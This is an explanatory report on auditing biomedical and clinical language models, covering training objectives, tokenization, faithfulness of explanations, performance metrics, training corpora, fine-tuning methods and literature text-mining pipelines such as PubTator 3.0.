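# Auditing Biomedical Language Models in Clinical and Research Use

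## Biomedical language models and what it means to audit one

A biomedical language model is a language model trained, or trained further, on biomedical or clinical text such as research papers, the notes that doctors and nurses write about patients, and medical exam questions. Researchers use some of these models to extract facts from the literature. Other models estimate from a patient's record how likely the patient is to return to hospital or die within a month, and some answer clinical questions in full sentences. An audit checks a specific claim about one of these models, for instance that its risk estimate depends on the patient's illness and would stay the same if the note were laid out differently.

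### Tokens, layers, activations and weights

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the general-purpose model that many biomedical models descend from, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer medical model of the same name with a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens.

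The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's numbers using the tokens around it. The word "discharge" therefore ends up with one set of numbers in a note about a wound and another in a note about going home. The numbers each layer produces are called activations, and they change with the input. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how each layer calculates. Training sets them, and they stay the same while the model is in use. BioClinical ModernBERT comes in two sizes, with 150 million and 396 million weights.

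Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that the information about one concept is spread over many numbers in a layer, and that each number is involved in many concepts. An auditor who looks inside a layer will therefore not find one number that stands for heart failure. Auditors need extra tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

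### Two ways to train on the same sentence

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Lyu, Wang and colleagues illustrate this in *Language model and its interpretability in biomedicine* with an example sentence that works for both main training objectives: "Hyperglycemia affects people who have diabetes."

In masked-token training, the developers hide some tokens and the model assigns a probability to every vocabulary entry that could fill each gap. If they hide "Hyperglycemia", the model can use all the remaining text, including "diabetes" at the far end. The training loss is the sum of −log p(hidden token | visible tokens) over the gaps, so a probability of 0.6 for the right token adds 0.51 to the loss and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Sounack and colleagues hid 30% of tokens in the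 first phase of training and 15% in the second. This kind of model, called an encoder, produces a numerical representation of the text, which a small added classifier can use to label a word or a whole note.

In next-token training, the model predicts each token using only the tokens before it. Given "Hyperglycemia affects people who have", it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is −log p(next token | earlier tokens), summed over the sentence. The model can't use "diabetes" to predict "Hyperglycemia", because "diabetes" comes later in the sentence. But it is a generative model, meaning it can write text by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text, and predicting the next one.

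A note-completion test in *BioMamba* illustrates how next-token prediction handles hospital shorthand. The input broke off after "HEART: RRR, no MRG", meaning a regular rate and rhythm with no murmurs, rubs or gallops. Mamba2, a general model, continued by giving the lungs and abdomen a regular rate and rhythm too. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, corrected this error, and a version with additional pretraining on biomedical text wrote the fullest continuation. The training objective rewards probable text, such as a normal lung exam, so even that version was producing likely findings that did not come from an examination of the patient.

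### Three families and the decisions they inform

Encoders trained on papers, such as the well-known BioBERT, mark the names of genes, drugs and diseases and classify the relations between them. In ChemProt, a standard benchmark of 1,820 research abstracts, the model must identify how a given chemical acts on a given protein. The output informs research decisions, such as which interaction to add to a database or which drug target a laboratory should follow up.

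Some encoders are trained on clinical notes because notes are written differently from research papers, which have been edited. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) gives the example of "no evidence of evidence of fracture", and of abbreviations that the note never spells out. *Lightweight transformers for clinical natural language processing* adds misspellings, personal style and the lack of a fixed structure, and concludes that models trained only on general and biomedical text do not always handle notes well. One clinical encoder, Clinical BERT, started from BioBERT and continued pretraining on notes from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. Models in this family inform decisions about individual patients and hospital beds, such as who is at risk of readmission, who can go home tomorrow and who may need palliative care.

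Generative medical models, such as Google's MedGemma and the smaller OpenBioLLM, answer questions and draft text. They affect which diagnosis a doctor considers next, and sometimes whether a patient sees a doctor at all.

The categories of biomedical language model overlap. BlueBERT's developers trained it on both papers and clinical notes. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* tested BioBERT, BlueBERT and a general generative model on the same task, finding drug reactions in primary care notes. The two encoders needed labelled notes to learn from, while the generative model needed only a written description of the task. An auditor should therefore ask what text a model was trained on and what form its output takes, because the model's name doesn't establish either.

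### What an audit is, and what access it needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. This report defines an audit slightly more narrowly, as a documented test, repeatable by others, of a stated claim about a model. A second auditor could check the claim that "the model misses no more deaths among women than among men at this hospital" and find it false, whereas "the model is safe" is too vague to test.

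An auditor's access to a model determines which claims they can test. Many open-weight models come without their training data or recipe. A fully open model, such as MeditronFO, comes with weights, data and training code.

| The auditor has | Tests this allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Score the model on test cases; edit an input and compare the answers; compare error rates between groups of patients | Failures that no test input happens to trigger; the internal cause of an error |
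| Weights as well | Record activations; calculate how strongly each word affects a prediction; suppress an internal feature; fine-tune the model | The origin of a learned pattern in the training text |
| Weights, training data and code | Search the data for the test questions; trace a pattern to particular notes; retrain without them | Performance in a hospital absent from the data |

Casper and colleagues treat data, code and documents as a separate kind of access, "outside-the-box", because a developer could share them without sharing the weights. Conversely, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even an auditor with the weights and source code typically does not get the training data. The paper also defends output-only testing as the minimum, because it examines the actual system and the auditor can repeat it after the developer changes the architecture. Casper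 and colleagues reply, in effect, that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out.

Recent experimental evidence is consistent with both positions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied what each could use. When the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, internal access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs. The result reversed when the task was to catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it had. The study used small classifiers and synthetic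 data, so the exact figures are of little use to a hospital. The general lesson still applies, which is that an auditor needs many outputs to check a claim about outputs, and usually needs other evidence as well to check a claim about what produced them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Audits most easily go wrong when they make claims about what caused a model's answer, because the model can give a convincing explanation of its own answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince a reader, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at the output.

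In an invented example, a hospital's heart failure clinic writes its notes on a template with its own header and a row of tick boxes. A model receives one of these notes and answers "acute heart failure", citing swollen legs, breathlessness and a raised blood marker. The diagnosis is right, and any cardiologist would accept the rationale. An auditor then deletes the header and boxes but leaves every finding in place, and the model's answer changes to pneumonia. When the auditor pastes the template onto the note of a patient with asthma, the model again answers "acute heart failure". Its explanation was plausible but unfaithful, because it had been using the template as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't describe the patient. The shortcut will fail when the clinic redesigns its form.

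In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) studied clinical encoders that predict death within 30 days of discharge. They found internal features that respond to template elements such as line breaks, semicolons, tick boxes like "(x) yes", and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. In one patient's note, suppressing such features corrected a confident false prediction of death. One chosen case is weak evidence, but they also ran a controlled comparison, in which blocking formatting features improved the predictions and blocking an equal number of mortality-related features made them worse. Ordinary wording can also mislead a model. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024), a classifier of chest X-ray reports had learned to treat "chest examination" as a sign of a normal result, and it labelled a sentence beginning "The chest examination found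 signs of disease" as "no finding". The average effect was small, since adding the phrase to every report lowered the share of abnormal reports the classifier caught by 2.2%.

Stripping out all template text would be hasty, though. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) warns that removing repeated passages can also remove real findings, for example from a standard physical exam.

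In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models, including MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, to answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and the share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). This shows that a correct answer is no evidence for the reasons given with it. The concepts whose deletion didn't change the answer may still have played a part, because a well-written exam question often contains several clues that are each enough to answer it.

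Asking doctors to rate the explanations will not fix this, because their ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since they would not need one if they already understood the model. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment, such as deleting the template above. Jacovi and Goldberg expect the result to be a matter of degree, with explanations faithful enough for some tasks and some kinds of input.

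### Measures of performance

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 40 will die within a month. It flags 100 patients, and 30 of those die.

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 30 of 100, or 0.30.
- Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags: 30 of 40, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.43.
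- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 equal to chance.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, so that about one in five of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% do die.

The list omits plain accuracy because a model can score high on it without identifying any deaths. In Mu and Chen's data, about 1,830 of the 49,832 notes belong to patients who died within 30 days, so a program that always predicts survival would be 96% accurate.

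One measure can also improve while another barely changes. In one of Mu and Chen's encoders, suppressing the formatting features raised F1 from 0.20 to 0.32 at the usual cut-off of 0.5, while AUROC stayed at about 0.85. When they chose the best cut-off for each version, the gain in F1 shrank to 0.03. Most of the improvement therefore came from where the scores fell relative to the cut-off, while the ranking of patients hardly changed. Calibration improved but remained poor, with predicted risks still off by 22 percentage points on average in a group where fewer than 4 in 100 died.

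Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*. They predicted which spine surgery patients would go home the next day, and used a clinical encoder to find words that revealed the outcome. After they masked those words, three of their four models had an AUROC of about 0.9 but identified none of the next-day discharges at the 0.5 cut-off. They interpreted the lower probability error after masking as better calibration. But their figures imply that about 4% of patients in that evaluation went home the next day, compared with 22% in their test set, and this kind of error is almost automatically small when the outcome is rare, so the lower error doesn't show that calibration improved.

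### What the auditor writes down first

The first entry is the decision the model informs. The same model's mortality scores may prompt a follow-up call or a conversation about palliative care, and these two uses need different evidence.

The next item is the population, which includes the hospital, the type of note and the years. In *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026) compared emergency triage notes from two hospitals and linked differences in staff wording to weaker detection of self-harm across sites. A good result at one hospital is evidence only about that hospital until someone repeats it elsewhere.

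Which measure matters most depends on the harm each kind of error does. Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted surgical notes by procedure in *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*. They favour precision for picking patients for a study and recall for filling a registry. When a model screens for self-harm, a missed case may lead to a death, while a false alarm takes up a clinician's time, so an auditor would set a minimum recall before looking at anything else.

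The last question is what access the auditor had, and the published result should include that answer too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, in which wider access and more time support more confident conclusions. For a discharge-note model with open weights, the four answers might produce the claim that, among adults leaving this hospital's intensive care unit in 2025, deleting the note template moves no patient across the risk threshold for a palliative care referral. An auditor can test that claim with the model's outputs alone, but if it proved false, the auditor would need the weights to find out why.

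## Building a biomedical language model

The developers of a biomedical language model choose the training text, the starting weights, the vocabulary, and a method for adapting the model to a task. An auditor can inspect each choice if the developers published enough about it, and many odd results in later tests are caused by one of these choices.

### The training text

Developers mostly draw on four kinds of text. Anyone can download abstracts from PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, and open-access full-text papers from its sister archive, PubMed Central. Researchers can get the hospital notes in MIMIC after taking a course on handling patient data and signing an agreement. Most other hospitals don't share their notes. The word counts below come from *BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) and *A large language model for electronic health records* (Yang, Chen and colleagues,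 2022), which describes a clinical encoder called GatorTron.

| Text | Amount | Who can read it | Bias to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 4.5 billion words in 2019 | Anyone | Edited research prose with little hospital shorthand |
| PubMed Central papers | 13.5 billion words in 2019 | Anyone | Funders' policies affect which papers get in |
| MIMIC-III notes | 0.5 billion words | Researchers who sign the agreement | Intensive care at one Boston hospital, 2001 to 2012 |
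| University of Florida Health notes | Over 82 billion words | Researchers inside the project | One health system in one state, 2011 to 2021 |

Adding more pretraining text doesn't always improve a model. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, trained an encoder called PubMedBERT on 3.2 billion words of abstracts, then tried adding full papers, for a total of 16.8 billion words. The average score on their benchmark, BLURB, fell from 81.16 to 81.01, and it reached 81.50 only after they trained for 60% longer. They point out that most of the test tasks use abstracts, so the result is weak evidence about a model meant to read methods sections.

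A corpus drawn from many datasets can still be narrow. Sounack and colleagues gathered 20 clinical datasets for BioClinical ModernBERT, including reports from Korea and Australia, but they acknowledge that MIMIC still makes up over 95% of the clinical text. Fourteen of the 20 datasets contribute fewer than a million tokens each, out of 2.8 billion. An auditor should therefore ask for token counts per dataset before accepting that a model's training data represents many hospitals. MIMIC's patients are also an unusual population for training a medical model. *Hurtful Words* (2020) reports that MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns.

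The way a hospital removes names from its notes also affects the model. MIMIC replaces them with placeholders, so a model trained on it gets no ordinary sentences containing a patient's name. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, saw the effect when they tested Clinical BERT on finding names, dates and other identifiers in notes. General BERT had an F1 of 93.9 on one such test, compared with 91.5 for the version they trained further on MIMIC. Sounack and colleagues added notes in which invented names replace the real ones. Their base model scored 82.7 on a different test of this kind, compared with 78.3 for the general model it started from. The invented names probably helped, but they didn't test them separately from the rest of the new text.

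An auditor can also check a published corpus for test material. Alsentzer and colleagues left the notes used in their test tasks in the pretraining text, expecting a negligible effect because those notes were such a small part of it. Two of Sounack and colleagues' five tests use notes from MIMIC-III and MTSamples, both of which are in their training corpus. The model was pretrained on the notes without the labels. This is a milder problem than training on the answers, but it still makes the notes less new to the model than a hospital's own would be.

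The newest source is the open web. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built DoctoBERT, a family of French encoders, from web pages. They scored each page by medical-term density, the share of its characters that are in medical terms. Keeping pages that scored at least 0.1 worked better than keeping those that looked educational, and combining the two filters worked best. They then had a language model rewrite pages into denser text, in styles that included terse clinical notes. They instructed the model not to invent medical facts, but it may still have done so. Auditors can check a sample of the rewritten pages against the originals, since Huang and colleagues released both.

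### Continuing from BERT or starting from scratch

Lee and colleagues built BioBERT by continued pretraining. They took BERT's weights, which came from training on 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, and trained them further on PubMed with the same masked-token task. The most widely used version took about 23 days on eight V100 GPUs. Gu and colleagues argued that biomedicine has enough text of its own to train a model without Wikipedia. They trained PubMedBERT from scratch in about five days on sixteen V100s.

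Lee and colleagues reported gains over the best earlier systems of 0.62 points in F1 for finding names, 2.80 points in F1 for classifying relations, and 12.24 points in mean reciprocal rank for answering questions. (Mean reciprocal rank averages a score for each question, which is 1 if the first answer is right, 1/2 if the second is, and so on.) These gains combine the effect of biomedical training with the difference between general BERT and the earlier systems. In question answering, general BERT beat the earlier systems by 7.0 points, and biomedical training added about 5.2. In finding names, general BERT was 2.01 points behind the earlier systems, and biomedical training added about 2.6.

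Gu and colleagues later fine-tuned all the encoders in the same way, which makes for a fairer comparison.

| Task and dataset | BERT | BioBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names, BC5-chem | 89.25 | 92.85 | 93.33 |
| Disease names, NCBI-disease | 85.67 | 89.13 | 87.82 |
| Chemical–protein relations, ChemProt | 71.86 | 76.14 | 77.24 |
| Sentence similarity, BIOSSES | 82.68 | 89.52 | 92.30 |
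| Yes/no questions, BioASQ | 70.36 | 84.14 | 87.56 |
| Yes/no/maybe questions, PubMedQA | 51.62 | 60.24 | 55.84 |
| BLURB average over six task types | 76.11 | 80.34 | 81.16 |

PubMedBERT wins on most tasks, but its average score overstates its advantage. BLURB gives each type of task equal weight, so the only sentence similarity dataset, which has just 20 test pairs, accounts for more than half of PubMedBERT's 0.82-point lead over BioBERT. Fine-tuning makes a larger difference than this lead. In *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Tinn and Cheng (2021) raised PubMedBERT's score from 81.16 to 82.75 with more stable fine-tuning and a wider search over settings. An auditor comparing two encoders should check that both were tuned with equal care.

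These scores are dated, but the models are still in use. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) builds on BioBERT and describes the choice as conservative.

### Clinical encoders

Alsentzer and colleagues trained one Clinical BERT starting from BioBERT and another starting directly from BERT. The whole procedure, on roughly two million notes, took 17 to 18 days on a single GPU, so an auditor could repeat it. On MedNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one clinical statement follows from another, accuracy was 77.6% for BERT, 80.8% for BioBERT and 82.7% for the Clinical BERT that started from BioBERT and so was trained on both papers and notes.

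The clinical training made Clinical BERT worse at tasks drawn from research papers. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 77.29 on these tasks, about three points below the BioBERT model it started from. Machine learning researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and it is a reason to retest a clinical model on any literature task it used to do well.

Yang and colleagues trained GatorTron, a much larger encoder, from scratch on 290 million notes from about 2.5 million patients, along with PubMed text, Wikipedia and MIMIC-III. The biggest version has 8.9 billion weights and took about six days to train on 992 A100 GPUs, which few auditors could afford to repeat. They trained the smallest version, with 345 million weights, on both the full corpus and a random quarter of it. Its MedNLI accuracy was 86.4% with the quarter and 86.7% with all the text, while the biggest version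 reached 90.2%. On questions about relations in patient records, though, the smallest version scored 4.5 points lower with the smaller corpus. Since the Florida notes are private, an outsider can test what GatorTron learned but can't trace it to a note. Researchers still use GatorTron, for example in *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models*.

Sounack and colleagues built BioClinical ModernBERT from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, taken before ModernBERT's final stage of training, when the learning rate was still high and the model could absorb new text easily. The first phase mixed papers with clinical notes, and the second used clinical text only. The mixing seems to have limited forgetting. From the first phase to the second, the base model's ChemProt score fell only from 90.2 to 89.9, and the large model's rose from 90.5 to 90.8. They released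 the training checkpoints along with the final weights, so an auditor who finds a suspicious pattern can check whether it was there before the clinical-only phase.

The training objective is also becoming harder to guess from the type of model. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) trains an encoder on next-token prediction for part of its continued pretraining.

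### How the vocabulary splits a drug name

A tokenizer's vocabulary is built from a corpus, which need not be the one the model is trained on. The usual method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins two pieces that often occur together, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words therefore end up whole, while rare ones stay in pieces. BERT's vocabulary comes from Wikipedia and books, where many medical words are rare, and Gu and colleagues found that it splits these words very differently from a vocabulary built from biomedical text.

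| Word | BERT's vocabulary | PubMedBERT's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| diabetes | diabetes | diabetes |
| lidocaine | lid-oca-ine | lidocaine |
| naloxone | na-lo-xon-e | naloxone |
| RecA (a gene) | Rec-A | RecA |
| acetyltransferase | ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e | acetyltransferase |

BioBERT, Clinical BERT and BlueBERT all used BERT's vocabulary. Lee and colleagues kept it so that BioBERT would stay compatible with BERT, and because a model can still learn what a word means from its pieces. But splitting words into more pieces makes the input longer. The average BioASQ question with its reference text comes to 702 pieces in BERT's vocabulary and 541 in PubMedBERT's, and Gu and colleagues cut the input off at 512. When they trained PubMedBERT with each vocabulary, the biomedical one raised the BLURB average by 1.2 points, and about three quarters of that gain came from BioASQ, which has 140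 test questions. Part of the gain may have come from fitting more of the text into the input.

Splitting words into tokens makes it harder to explain a prediction word by word. Attribution methods give each token a score, so "naloxone" gets four scores in BioBERT, and the auditor has to combine them. Suppose the scores are 0.30, −0.10, 0.25 and −0.05, and the single token "diabetes" in the same note scores 0.20. If the auditor adds the four scores, naloxone gets 0.40 and ranks above diabetes. If the auditor averages them, naloxone gets 0.10 and ranks below it. This choice alone changes the ranking, so an auditor who publishes a heat map should state which rule they used.

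Deletion tests have a similar problem. Removing only "xon" leaves three fragments that don't form a word, and the model may react to the odd input more than to the missing drug. The auditor should remove all four pieces together. In training, a model can often guess a hidden piece from the rest of the word, so Gu and colleagues hid whole words at a time, and scores improved with either vocabulary.

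### Fitting an encoder to a task

A head is a small classifier that developers add to an encoder. It is often a single layer that computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the encoder's list of numbers for a token, W and b are new weights, and softmax converts the results into probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both the head and the encoder. Developers can add any of the following heads to the same PubMedBERT model.

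A labelling head uses the numbers that represent each token to classify it as beginning a name, continuing one or lying outside any name. In "Naloxone reversed the overdose", a drug-finding head should mark only "Naloxone". Gu and colleagues found that a simpler scheme, with only "inside" and "outside" labels, worked about as well.

A relation head classifies a whole sentence from the numbers the model computes for a special token at its start. Developers usually first replace the two names being classified with placeholders such as GENE and DISEASE. This marks the pair and stops the model from memorising which names go together. When Gu and colleagues left the original names in and used only the opening token, F1 on ChemProt fell from 77.24 to 50.52. Much of that fall came from the missing markers, because the score recovered to 75.48 when the head read the numbers for the two names directly.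 The auditor needs the code for this step as well as the weights, since the same weights can perform very differently if a hospital skips the replacement.

A document head uses the same opening token but labels an entire abstract or note, for instance with the hallmarks of cancer it discusses. The auditor should find out how much of the document the model reads. BioBERT and Clinical BERT read at most 512 tokens, while BioClinical ModernBERT reads up to 8,192. Sounack and colleagues tested models on labelling patient notes with conditions and measured an F1 of 26.6 for BioBERT and 58.1 for the base version of BioClinical ModernBERT. They credit the longer input for part of the gain. Input length can't explain all of it, because Clinical-BigBird reads 4,096 tokens and scored 26.5.

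Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the dataset has the same name. BioBERT's F1 on ChemProt is 76.14 in Gu and colleagues' table and 89.5 in Sounack and colleagues'. The second figure is a weighted F1 over six classes, including "none", and this probably explains most of the difference.

Developers can also leave the encoder's weights alone and train a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where A and B are thin matrices of rank r and α is a fixed scaling number. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank of 16 means training 32,000 numbers instead of the million that full fine-tuning would change. In *OpenMed NER*, Panahi (2025) adapted PubMedBERT and two other encoders this way, first on 350,000 passages of medical text and then on 12 named-entity recognition datasets, training less than 1.5% of the weights. Training each model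 took under 12 hours on one GPU. An auditor who gets the add-on as a separate file can switch it off and see which predictions it changed.

### Making a generative medical model

Generative medical models usually begin as general ones. The developers of BioMistral and Meditron took open general models and continued to train them on medical text to predict the next token. *A Comprehensive Survey of Foundation Models in Medicine* (2024) reports that Meditron has 70 billion weights and was trained on 48.1 billion medical tokens. An auditor who has the training corpus can search it for the source of a false claim the model makes.

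GatorTronGPT, GatorTron's generative relative, is an exception because its developers trained it from scratch. *A Study of Generative Large Language Model for Medical Research and Healthcare* (2023) reports that they trained it on 277 billion words of clinical and general text, then used it to generate 20 billion words of synthetic clinical text for training another encoder, GatorTronS. If GatorTronGPT repeated an error often enough, GatorTronS could learn it even if no real patient's note contained it.

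In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with good answers. It still learns to predict the next token, but usually only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. In practice, the term overlaps with continued pretraining. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes its continued pretraining stage as supervised fine-tuning. An auditor should therefore look at the training examples rather than rely on the label.

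Distillation trains a model, called the student, on the probabilities of another model, called the teacher. For each token, MedGemma 1.5's developers sampled 256 entries from a larger teacher's vocabulary, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, and trained the student to match those probabilities. The loss is −Σ p(teacher) log p(student), summed over the sampled entries. If the teacher gives "pneumonia" 0.7 and "oedema" 0.2, the student learns to reproduce both probabilities, not just the most likely answer, but it also learns the teacher's mistakes. The MedGemma 1.5 report describes the main teacher only as a large instruction-tuned model, so outsiders cannot test it for the same mistakes.

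In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes high-rated answers more likely. For microscope slides, MedGemma 1.5's rule was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference report. A report that says "no tumour" where the reference says "tumour" can still score well because nearly all the other words match, so an auditor who knows the rule can look for reversed findings like this.

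The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which reviews recent medical models, explains that developers often use another language model as the judge when no reference answer exists. It notes that ConRub-Med, after training on rubric scores, did better on HealthBench Hard, a test of open-ended health answers, but worse on multiple-choice questions. The report also shows how complicated training has become. Baichuan-M3's developers train separate specialist medical models by reinforcement learning and then distil them into one, and Cura 1T, with a trillion weights, goes through a self-improvement loop in which humans approve the steps.

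MedGemma 1.5 also shows why training data matters when interpreting a headline result. For this version, the developers added training questions from EHRQA, a set of questions about synthetic patient records, to the small model's data for the first time. The model's accuracy on EHRQA rose from 67.6% in the previous version to 89.6%. On EHRNoteQA, which the developers kept out of development, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.4%. The EHRNoteQA result is the better guide to how the model would perform on unfamiliar records. On PubMedQA, the new version scored nearly six points lower than the previous one.

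### What the current releases disclose

Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. Mohta and Golden (2026), in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, call it the company's most advanced open model for healthcare. The larger version has 25.2 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token, according to Faisal's *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (2026). A smaller version runs on phones and laptops. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, up from 69.1%. Because the base model has changed from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, an audit of MedGemma 1.5 can suggest what to test in the new version but can't replace testing it.

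MedGemma 1.5 has open weights, but according to The Decoder, Google's terms forbid using them for direct diagnosis or treatment without approval as a medical device. The terms also require developers to pass this restriction on to anyone who uses what they build.

A model's name is also a poor way to identify it. *Fine-tuning foundational models to code diagnoses from veterinary health records* (2024) uses a ClinicalBERT from Fudan University, trained on 1.2 billion words of clinical records and unrelated to Alsentzer and colleagues' model. Even papers that cite MIMIC-III as the training text report different sizes for ClinicalBERT. Yang and colleagues report 110 million weights, while *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* reports 135 million. Clinical ModernBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT are also separate models. The auditor should record the exact file and version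 tested.

Phrases such as "freely available" in the table below are the developers' own descriptions, not licences. A hospital would need to read the terms that come with the files.

| Model | Training text | Weights | Code | Licence or stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | Public papers, on top of BERT's Wikipedia and books | Public | Fine-tuning code public | "Freely available" |
| PubMedBERT | Public abstracts, downloaded in February 2020 | Public | Pretraining based on NVIDIA's public code | Released "for the community" |
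| Clinical BERT | MIMIC-III, on agreement | Public | Public repository | Released for "public use" |
| GatorTron | Mostly private Florida notes | Public | Built with Megatron-LM | "Publicly available" |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | Public papers and 20 named clinical datasets | Public, with training checkpoints | Public | Released "to support further research" |
| OpenMed NER | Named mix of abstracts, trial descriptions and MIMIC-III | Public | Settings published in detail | Apache 2.0 |
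| DoctoBERT | French web text, released in original and rewritten form | Public | Text-selection pipeline public | Released publicly |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Additions listed with sizes, many of them internal to Google | Public | Source code under Apache 2.0 | Google's health AI terms, with limits on clinical use |

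## Using the model for text mining and checking what it extracts

Text mining turns statements in research papers into database entries that scientists can search and count, such as "HDAC4 binds Runx2". *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) reports that PubMed grows by more than 1.5 million articles a year, which is more than any team of curators can read. Software therefore extracts most of the facts, and a scientist who finds one in a database may never see the sentence it came from. An auditor has to estimate how many entries are wrong and how many facts are missing.

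### From an abstract to database entries

Mraz and colleagues illustrate the process with an abstract about proteins that control hypertrophy, the enlargement of cells.

Named entity recognition uses a labelling model to find names in text and mark their type. For example, the model marks "PTHrP", "HDAC4", "Mef2" and "Runx2" as genes or proteins, and "hypertrophy" as a disease or physical trait.

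Normalization links each name to an identifier in a reference database, so different spellings of one gene count as the same gene. PTHrP, for example, appears in the NCBI Gene database under the symbol PTHLH. *Integrating AI-powered text mining from PubTator into the manual curation workflow* (Wiegers, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven other ways papers write "aryl hydrocarbon receptor". Each species has its own gene identifiers, so the software must also work out whether the paper is about humans or mice. "Mef2" is harder still because it names a family of genes, each with its own identifier. One name can also mean two things. When the developers of *OmixLitMiner 2*, a literature search tool, ran a PubMed keyword search for the protein MEN1, they got a paper about a patient with MEN-1, a tumour syndrome. A search that used normalized names left that paper out.

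Relation extraction determines whether the abstract states a relation between two entities and, if so, what type. Here the output has five relations: PTHrP and HDAC4 each reduce hypertrophy, Mef2 increases Runx2, and HDAC4 binds both Mef2 and Runx2. The five entities form ten pairs, so the model also has to leave the other five pairs unlinked.

### PubTator 3 and its measured accuracy

PubTator 3.0, a free service of the US National Library of Medicine, runs these steps on all of PubMed. *PubTator 3.0* (Wei, Allot and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline, which processes new articles every week. A model called AIONER finds mentions of genes, diseases, chemicals, species, genetic variants and cell lines. Separate programs then normalize the names. GNorm2 handles genes and species, TaggerOne handles diseases and cell lines, the NLM-Chem tagger handles chemicals, and tmVar3 handles variants.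 Finally, a model called BioREx sorts relations into 12 types, such as "treat", "cause" and "inhibit".

The database held over 1.6 billion entity annotations and 33 million relations when Wei and colleagues described it. The entities come from abstracts and open-access full papers, but the relations come only from abstracts, so the database will not include a drug interaction that a paper mentions only in its results section.

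Wei and colleagues tested recognition and normalization together on BioRED, a set of hand-labelled abstracts. They counted an identifier as correct if it belonged to the abstract.

| Entity type | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 90.6 | 79.4 | 84.6 |
| Diseases | 75.3 | 83.4 | 79.2 |
| Chemicals | 83.3 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| Species | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.2 |
| Cell lines | 76.0 | 86.4 | 80.9 |
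| Variants | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

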